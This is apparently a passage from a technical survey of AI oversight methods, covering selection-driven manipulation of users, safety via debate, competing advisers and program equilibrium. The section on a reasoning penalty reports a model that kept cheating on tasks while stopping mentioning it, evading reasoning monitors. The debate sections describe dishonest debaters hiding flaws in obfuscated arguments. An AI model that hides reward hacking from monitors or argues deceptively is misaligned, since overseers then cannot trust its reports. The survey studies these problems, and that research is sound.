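Overseers must choose between accuracy and safety. The results of an action are usually the best evidence of whether it was good, but judging by results rewards whatever the agent did to produce them. At the extreme, an overseer who lets every action play out in the real world and approves it according to the final reward is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

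### Selection around a short-sighted learner

Something outside the learner can also create the path. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that can change the data they will later receive. They add an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%.

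In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its present reward but raises the next one by more. Suppose the decrease is 0.5 points and the increase is 1 point. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should always defect. But over ten steps, a learner that always cooperates earns 9 × 1 − 10 × 0.5 = 4 points, while one that always defects earns nothing. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator.

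Krueger and colleagues found that adding the outer loop could make short-sighted learners cooperate in their test, which meant giving up reward now to change their own future circumstances. A short horizon was meant to prevent this. Q-learning sometimes cooperated too. In a simulated recommendation system where users' interests shifted in response to what they saw, learners with a strong outer loop improved their results partly by changing the users.

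Neither result contradicts the proof about short horizons. That proof concerns the reward each learner optimizes, while the outer loop selects learners by their total reward over many steps. A diagram of the whole process would include a path from today's posts to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and finally to which learner survives. A company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks creates the same path, even if it trained each recommender on single clicks.

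Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the learners among several copies of the environment, so that a learner rarely benefits from the changes it caused. Learners passed the simple test when rotated this way. The remedy would be harder to apply to a recommender that affects all its users' opinions at once, since every copy of the environment would then contain people it had influenced.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

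Developers often read a language model's written reasoning to check whether the model is cheating. If the reasoning affects the reward, the model can get more reward by changing what the developers see.

This happened by accident at Google, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the figures.

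| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If cheating rose by the same 26% as its associated features, then silent cheating roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed cheating fell by only about a tenth. Someone who counted the suspicious terms would have thought the model was improving.

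In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but not that the model intended to mislead anyone, since training would favour attempts with less incriminating reasoning whatever the model intended. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

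The penalty may not always matter so much. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid it, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

### Influence without an incentive

An agent that gains nothing from influencing people may still influence them. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition leaves out side effects, such as when every optimal policy changes someone's opinions in the same way even though those opinions never affect the reward. Suppose users with unchanged opinions would click on the inflammatory feed 52% of the time instead of 45%. A recommender with a path-specific objective would show it, and the users would end up just as angry as if the recommender had meant to anger them.

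Defenders of the approach can answer that accidental influence is usually weaker because the recommender isn't searching for it. If 10 of 1,000 feeds are inflammatory, and they appeal no more than the rest to users whose opinions haven't changed, the recommender will choose one about 1% of the time. A recommender rewarded for changing opinions would look for those ten. This answer is convincing when a feed's appeal has little to do with its effect on opinions. It is weak for feeds that provoke anger, which may well both attract clicks and change opinions. To prevent that harm, designers would have to specify which changes in opinion are bad, which the incentive approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

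Removing an incentive from training also doesn't remove a goal the model already has. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with an established character may pursue cheats that its training doesn't reward. A model that has learned to seek reward in general might do the same if it expects someone to reward the result later.

Carey and Everitt avoid both problems by setting conditions on what the agent does, whatever its reasons. They require that people ask for shutdown whenever they should, which rules out the agent misleading them about shutdown, deliberately or by accident. Such a condition is also easier to test than an intention because testers don't need access to the agent's internal workings. But the requirement covers only decisions about shutdown, and it permits other manipulation if the agent does enough good to compensate. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent could cure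 cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

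## Honest debate between debaters with limited computation

An overseer who approves an agent's steps one at a time can reward only plans the overseer understands. To get past this limit, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AIs to argue against each other before a human judge who knows less than either. Each AI gains only by winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's lies, and the judge relies on it to do so.

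The original guarantee of honesty assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. Later protocols do without this assumption, but they cover fewer questions.

### One path through a large argument

The two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then picks the winner. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can consider just this line of argument and ignore everything else about the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

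Irving and colleagues analyze an idealized version of debate in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They prove that if both debaters play optimally, a debate of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Without a debate, a judge that checks a proposed solution can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

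The proof treats a debate as a chain of alternating choices. If each debater makes one statement, the first debater wins when it has a statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y the second debater makes. A standard result in complexity theory is that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a chain with polynomially many turns.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose a debater claims there are 173.

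1. It must say how many of them are below 512. The true counts are 97 below 512 and 75 above, so at least one of its two counts is wrong.
2. The opponent points to a half with a wrong count, and the debater has to split that half in the same way.
3. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate takes only 200 rounds. But the opponent has to know which half is wrong each time, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10³⁰ steps. The proof needs unlimited computation to identify the wrong half. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

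### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose the question is whether a 2,048-bit number N is prime, and N is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to show that N isn't prime, but neither can find its factors quickly. The dishonest debater says that N is prime because it has no factors. It splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor as far as either debater can tell, and claims that none of them contains a factor, which is true of nine of the ten.

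The honest debater has to challenge one interval, which its opponent then splits into ten more. If the honest debater guesses, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right interval three rounds in a row, and reaching a single number takes about 300 rounds. A debater that could pick the right interval every time would end up with a factor of N, so identifying the bad step is as hard as factoring.

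The honest debater can only say that one of the ten statements must be wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is true. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, false arguments like this one win, and if the judge rejects every argument that might contain a hidden flaw, long true arguments lose. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, ten checks have only a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

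Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool a judge, who could learn that factors are hard to find and so expect nobody to find one. The physics arguments worry them more because the honest ones were also long and depended on many steps. They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough that only many errors would make it wrong. Each of the two repairs that followed relies on one of these conditions.

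### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the prover, the debater defending an answer, to commit to a complete argument. In the simplest version:

1. The prover writes out every step of the argument.
2. The challenger names a step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those steps and checks the one in dispute, asking for human judgement if necessary.

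An honest challenger works through the argument independently and names the first step that differs from its own. The challenger's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even if the prover has unlimited computation, and the number of human judgements stays constant. The factoring trick fails because the false argument would have to list every trial division, and no debater could write them all out.

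A second version allows for human judges who don't always agree. Suppose the debaters are reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and the prover says there is a 75% probability that a human would find a clear flaw in one of them. If the challenger objects, many people judge that study, and the prover wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. The side with the correct answer wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure.

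This works only if small errors don't build up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that if the probability of every human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², so it is constant if K is, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a more careful proof could probably reduce this.

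The main limitation is that someone must be able to write out an argument that people could check from beginning to end. The debaters must also predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

### Assigning probabilities to subclaims

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to splitting claims, but no longer require the honest debater to find the flaw. The second debater, now called the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

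1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims. A random draw from these, combined by an agreed rule, produces a new answer to the claim.
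4. The prover gains if the new answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator gets the opposite payoff.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes. At the last level, human judgement replaces the random draw.

In the factoring example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so on average it gains nothing by claiming that 90% is too high or too low for the statement it chooses.

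A dishonest estimator could use the same probabilities against a true argument that needs all ten of its steps. The estimator would be completely wrong about the claim, but the prover could show an error of only 10 percentage points on any one step. The protocol therefore raises the stakes by a factor of ρ each round and makes a stability assumption, which requires that errors shrink by at most that factor. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

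| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support a drug; the majority decides | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| All ten steps of a proof must hold | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| 50 of 99 studies support a drug; the majority decides | 1 of 50 | 50 |

An honest prover that can answer every subclaim and keeps its arguments stable earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, where d is the number of levels. For any given prover, some estimator with more computation keeps the prover's average payoff below roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The extra computation grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims, a factor of about a billion for ten. This limit on the payoff holds even if the argument is unstable, so the protocol may reject a true argument but doesn't reward a false one. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition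 of stability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then consider approximate equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator responds, and neither could gain more than α by doing something else. If the prover can answer the subclaims and the arguments are stable on nearly all questions, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium, provided that

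α < ε/ρ^(d+1).

With ρ = 4, five levels, stakes of 1 in the last round and a target of 95% accuracy, α must be below about 0.0000024. The guarantee tolerates only a tiny amount of planning error because honesty has such a small margin.

### Choosing a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and strengthens its guarantee. The prover splits the claim and answers every subclaim. The challenger calculates ρ for these answers, and the prover loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random to split further, and a human checks the subclaim they reach at the last level.

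The challenger chooses its probabilities so that if the claim is false, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer. For example, if the prover says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug but no majority does, then at most 49 support it, so the prover is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A random pick from the 66 finds one of those with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. Over d levels, the challenger catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every final question could take 99⁵ checks, or about 9.5 billion.

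Honesty is now each side's best strategy on every question rather than on average, whatever the other side does. As in auctions that stay truthful without finding the optimum, the guarantee relies on a rule that a player with limited computation can follow exactly, and the challenger never has to know where the flaw is.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better with these arguments if it can only obtain human judgements, not information about how people reach them. They also describe a different 2026 approach by Chen, Kalai and Xi that uses a single prover. This approach also works for computations whose result remains correct when a small share of the human answers are wrong.

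The restriction to stable arguments excludes most long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest. The requirement that the honest prover answer every subclaim correctly is a more awkward problem. An honest prover that mispredicts the human's verdict on one final question in a thousand would lose about one debate in a thousand. In the example, a liar is guaranteed to lose only that often, so the judge couldn't tell the two apart by counting losses.

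### Competing advisers

Competition can also help a user whose AI advisers have objectives that depend on what the user does, not on who wins an argument. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) assume that some weighted average of the advisers' objectives is within ε of the user's, even if no single adviser's is. For example, each medical AI might favour the drugs of the company that sponsors it. If every company sponsors one, these biases can cancel out in the average.

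Suppose that a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user which action is best. Then in every Nash equilibrium, where no adviser gains by changing its strategy alone, the user does at most 2ε worse than with that aligned adviser. The proof has three steps:

1. No adviser would gain by switching to the strategy of a perfectly aligned one.
2. The weighted average of the advisers' objectives therefore wouldn't rise either.
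3. That average is within ε of the user's objective both before and after the switch, so the user would gain at most 2ε.

If each adviser could still gain up to α by switching, the same steps give a loss of at most 2ε + α. The guarantee therefore weakens in proportion to the advisers' planning error, and much more slowly than in prover-estimator debate.

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who doesn't always pick the best-looking action, but picks each with probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is its estimated value. Suppose that talking to an aligned adviser would leave each estimate wrong by at most εᵤ. The user's loss, compared with having that adviser and choosing in the same noisy way, is then at most

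2ε + e^(4λεᵤ) − 1.

With n actions, the noise alone reduces value by at most log(n)/λ, as measured by the user's own estimates. The table assumes ten actions, each worth between 0 and 1, and an estimation error of 0.001.

| λ | Loss from noisy choices | Loss from estimation error | Total, before adding 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
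| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Beyond a certain point, making the user more precise worsens the bound, because tiny differences between estimates then change the choice. If the estimation error were 0.01, the bound at λ = 20 would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

The assumption about the advisers' average is plausible when their biases differ. In one test, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of the same prompt. A weighted combination of those judgements matched the ones from the original prompt much better than any single rewording did. But averaging doesn't cancel a bias that all advisers share, such as one that comes from every provider wanting people to spend more time with its product.

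### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

These theorems describe equilibria, and nobody has proved that training neural networks against each other leads to one. Irving and colleagues only hoped that some form of gradient descent would find an approximate equilibrium. They warned that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments and then start losing to them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists for prover-estimator debate by describing a procedure that would construct it, but nobody can run the procedure because each step needs the true answers. They suggest that developers can judge whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff. This test is reliable only if the estimator is good, since a dishonest prover could also earn a high payoff against a poorly trained one.

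Li and colleagues argue that their protocol should be much easier to train, because each side's best strategy no longer depends on the other's. But the margin is still small, since in the five-level example a lie may reduce the prover's chance of winning by only 1/1,024. By the margin rule, a prover within 0.0001 of optimal could lie on up to 10% of questions. Running 3,070 debates on each question and requiring the prover to win them all would lower that limit to about 0.01%, but it would require 3,070 human judgements per question and a prover that almost never makes an honest mistake.

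Experiments have mostly tested whether debate makes judges more accurate. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier, raising its accuracy from 59% with random pixels to 89%. Li and colleagues report that later studies found some evidence that debate helps limited language models judge other models' answers. Human judges may be harder to help, since *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that cognitive biases undermine debate. A debater that wins by exploiting such a bias could be playing optimally, in which case better training would make the problem worse.

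## Cooperation between programs that can read or simulate each other

In a prisoner's dilemma both players can gain by cooperating, whereas debaters can gain only at each other's expense. Suppose each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once both defect.

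If the players are programs that can read each other's code, each can base its move on how the other would move. Programs with unlimited time to reason about each other can then cooperate even if they meet only once. Real programs have to stop reasoning at some point. Cooperation based on proofs disappears if they stop too early, while cooperation based on simulation weakens gradually.

### Cooperating only with copies

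*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a game in which each player submits a program to play for it. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies earn 2 points each, while a player who submits anything else against this program faces defection and earns at most 1.

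The same method works in other games. If one player submits an unexpected program, the others' programs switch to whatever strategies hold that player's payoff down the most. Tennenholtz proved that players can use this method to reach any combination of payoffs that independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them down to. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

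Comparing two texts takes almost no computation, so limits on computing hardly matter here. But the method fails if the programs differ at all. If one programmer adds even a comment to the code, both programs defect.

### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analysed a program called FairBot, whose choice depends on what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also describe what programs do. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

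Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress and then to mutual defection. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: if arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it proves φ itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this as a strengthening of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is the special case where φ is a contradiction.

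Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first program's code guarantees that if B is provable, A is true. The second program's code guarantees that if A is provable, B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Arithmetic can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
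4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The outcome depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. A program could instead cooperate *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect. The same four steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two such programs defect against each other.

Step 1 assumes a perfect search, which finds a proof whenever one exists. Proofs can have any length, so no real program can search this way.

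### Proofs of limited length

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) replaces the unlimited search with one that any computer could in principle complete. FairBot_k checks every proof of up to k characters and defects unless one of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of FairBot_k would do against each other, none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

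The bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) and a length limit f(k). Suppose a proof system can prove, for every k, that

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow faster than log k, assuming that describing a proof in the system's own language lengthens it only in proportion. Critch expects this of practical proof systems. For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is just k, which grows much faster than log k.

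The proof uses a self-referential statement ψ(k), which reads "If ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true." Here "short" means within a limit between log k and f(k).

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof. The system can check that proof, and so can also prove that a short proof of ψ(k) exists. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k).
2. For large enough k, the combined proof is still shorter than f(k), so by the theorem's assumption p(k) is true.
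3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if ψ(k) has a short proof, p(k) is true. But this is exactly what ψ(k) says, so they have proved ψ(k) for all large k at once.
4. Applying this general proof to a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k down, which is proportional to log k. For large enough k, the result counts as short. So ψ(k) does have a short proof, and by step 3 p(k) is true.

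"Large enough" therefore means the limit k exceeds the length of the proof of cooperation, which grows slowly with k. Suppose this proof takes 1,000 + 50 log₂ k characters. With k = 1,000, the proof takes about 1,500 characters, so the programs don't find it, defect and earn 1 each. With k = 2,000, it takes about 1,550, so they find it, cooperate and earn 2 each. The programs switch from defection to cooperation at around k = 1,530, with no partial cooperation above or below that point. Critch proves that a threshold exists but doesn't estimate it.

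A program with the opposite default cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of it will cooperate if their limit on proof length is too low for any such proof, and defect once the limit is high enough.

FairBot_k always finishes, but it isn't a tractable approximation. Even if proofs used only two symbols, there would be about 10⁴⁶⁰ texts of 1,530 characters to check. A practical theorem prover would skip nearly all of them, so it could miss a proof that exists, and step 1 of the FairBot argument would no longer hold.

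Suppose two programs each cooperate only if they find a proof that the other will, but each program's search randomly misses an existing proof 1% of the time. Neither program is then certain to cooperate, so a sound proof system can't prove that either will, and both always defect. Cooperation would return if each program instead accepted a proof that its opponent cooperates *with probability at least 99%*, and the programmers could prove that the search misses at most 1% of existing proofs. Löb's argument would then work again, and an opponent could exploit the program at most 1% of the time.

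### Which opponents a proof can cover

FairBot can cooperate despite many differences that would stop Tennenholtz's program from cooperating. Barasz and colleagues explain that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and different proof systems. The two systems may contradict each other, as long as they share a core strong enough to carry out the argument for cooperation.

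Critch proves a similar result for programs with different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists within its limit. The limit must also allow for the length of the opponent's code, since proofs about longer programs take more characters. Two such programs cooperate if both limits exceed a common threshold, even if one limit is a thousand times the other. But if one program's limit is too short for the proof it needs, that program defects, and so the other does too.

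*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of these length-limited programs in Lean, a computer proof checker. Some of its results depend on an open question about how long certain proofs have to be.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could earn 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take those points. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. So the theory doesn't show that programs that can prove things about each other will cooperate with harmless ones.

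PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for its second proof than for its first. Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires showing that arithmetic never proves the false statement that the defector cooperates. This depends on assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself. If PrudentBot used the weaker system for both proofs, it would fail to cooperate even with copies of itself.

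Some opponents would cooperate but are too hard to predict. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow versions of FairBot. Any program of the type they study that defects against a program that always defects will also defect against every version of FairBot past some point in the series. Large neural networks are a more practical problem, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what they will do.

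### Simulating the opponent

A program can find out its opponent's move without a proof by running the opponent's code. If both programs always do this, neither finishes, because each simulation starts another. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this with a program that immediately cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move.

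When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations inside simulations. Eventually a program in the chain cooperates outright. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each earlier program in the chain, so both players cooperate. Each chain contains 1/ε programs on average, counting the first, which is 20 for ε = 0.05.

A program that always defects benefits from the outright cooperation 5% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10 points. This is less than the 2 points it would earn by cooperating. Defecting earns more only if ε is above one half.

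Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the program and FairBot also cooperate with each other, so players needn't agree in advance on which kind to use.

### When a simulation runs out of time

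A chain has no maximum length, so a real computer must sometimes cut one off. Suppose it stops each chain after 20 programs and counts an unfinished simulation as defection. With ε = 0.05, the probability that none of the 20 programs cooperates outright is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so each player cooperates about 64% of the time. But the two players run separate chains. If their random numbers are independent, both cooperate only 0.64², or about 41%, of the time. If they used the same random numbers, their chains would end together and both would cooperate about 64% of the time.

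| Maximum levels | Each program cooperates | Both cooperate, with independent random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 41% |
| 50 | 92% | 85% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Cooperation recovers smoothly as the limit rises, unlike with FairBot_k. However, the cutoff means the two programs are no longer in exact equilibrium. With a limit of 20 levels, they earn 1.64 points each on average. A player who switches to an unconditional cooperator earns 2, because the opponent's simulation then finishes at once and shows cooperation. The gain from switching is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and it falls to 0.006 with a limit of 100 levels.

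A larger ε shortens the chains. At ε = 0.25, both programs cooperate more than 99% of the time with a 20-level limit. But a constant defector would earn 1.5 points instead of 1.1, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

Counting an unfinished simulation as cooperation would ensure that two copies always cooperate, but it would also let an opponent exploit the program by being slow. Suppose each program has 20 seconds, including any time it spends on simulations, and the opponent does nothing for 19.9 seconds and then defects. The opponent finishes in time in the real game but not in a simulation that starts a fraction of a second later, so the other program cooperates. The slow program earns 3 points and the other earns nothing. If unfinished simulations count as defection, being slow earns only 1.10 points. The spectrum auction was similarly safe because its software treated an unfinished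 check as a "no".

One compromise is for the program to cooperate in a third of unfinished cases. With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 20 levels, two copies then both cooperate 58% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.76. A deliberately slow opponent averages 1.73, so it gains nothing by stalling.

### More players and other bargains

Oesterheld's method fails with three players, because each program may have to simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations can grow forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by fixing the depth in advance. Each program uses a list of random numbers to set how many levels deep it simulates, then gives the programs it simulates a shortened list, which makes their depths smaller. The programs have to store and reuse the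 results of earlier simulations, since otherwise their average running time would be infinite for small ε.

The payoffs these programs can achieve depend on whether they share a source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that if all players share one, they can reach any possible combination of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Without a shared source, they can't reach some of these combinations.

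In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three times in four, depending on a random number that stays the same throughout another program's simulations. A quarter of the time, all of the second pirate's simulations of the first show cooperation, and the same is true of the third pirate's. Because the random numbers are independent, neither program can determine whether the first pirate is defecting in the real game, and the two can't coordinate their punishment. However they respond, the first pirate averages at least 10.66 pieces, so universal cooperation is not an equilibrium.

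This problem disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's move. The prisoner's dilemma used here has this form, since defecting adds 1 point to a player's own payoff and cooperating adds 2 to the other's. Cooper and colleagues also prove that no program in a broad class of simulation-based programs can reach every bargain in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers. Exactly which bargains these programs can reach without them is still unknown.

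### Limits that create cooperation

Limits on computation can make players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they would otherwise defect. Suppose two players meet for exactly 100 rounds and can't read each other's code. *Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out the standard argument that they will defect throughout. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect then. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, a defection in round 99 also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Each player earns 100 points, whereas cooperating in every round would have earned each 200.

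Now suppose the players are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat needs only two states. Against tit for tat, a machine's total over 100 rounds is

102 + (number of times it cooperates in the first 99 rounds) − (1 if it cooperates in the last round).

Always cooperating therefore earns 200. The only way to earn more is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 201. This takes a machine with 100 states, because its opponent cooperates in every round and only the machine's own state can distinguish one round from the next. If every machine has at most 99 states, none can earn more than 200 against tit for tat, so two tit-for-tat machines are in equilibrium.

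The game theorist Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation can survive even if the machines have far more states than there are rounds. If the number of states is at most a fixed power of the number of rounds, players in a long enough game can come as close as they like to full cooperation in equilibrium. In 1994 the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended this to any number of states that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. With exponentially many states, defection is the only equilibrium. Machines with more states than rounds can cooperate because players can require each other to remember complicated patterns of moves, which use up the states they would need to count rounds.

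These guarantees weaken as the agents become more capable. In the 100-round example, a machine with one extra state can break the equilibrium, although it gains only 1 point in 200 by doing so. Because the gain is so small, imperfect planning can also sustain cooperation without any limit on memory. If both players settle for a strategy within 1 point of the best reply, they can both play tit for tat for all 100 rounds. The argument for constant defection therefore depends on exact optimization at least as much as the proofs of cooperation do.

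### Language models as readers of code

Language models offer another way to predict what a program will do, since they can read its code and form a judgement without proving anything. Earlier attempts to have programs analyse one another went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random.

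Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models understand such code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

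Accuracy of this kind would allow some cooperation but not guarantee it. If two players each independently misjudged a cooperative opponent one time in eight, both would cooperate about 77% of the time. A program that cooperates with a defector by mistake is also exploitable in a way that FairBot isn't.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before writing its next program, the model could study the opponent's previous one. Each pairing went through ten of these cycles, and the experiment had ten independent runs. The model's instructions were to maximize its own payoff, to do so without exploiting its opponent, or to use deception where that helped.

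The programs relied on reading their opponent's code mostly in the first cycle. After that, the model wrote simpler programs, often variants of tit for tat, that responded to the opponent's moves. It still considered the opponent's code when writing them, and a judge model classified only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had done. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which the more successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the type that simply maximized its payoff took over.

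This experiment only partly matches the conditions of the theorems, because it used neither formal proofs nor a single-round game. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without anyone reading code, so the results can't show how much of the cooperation came from being able to read it.

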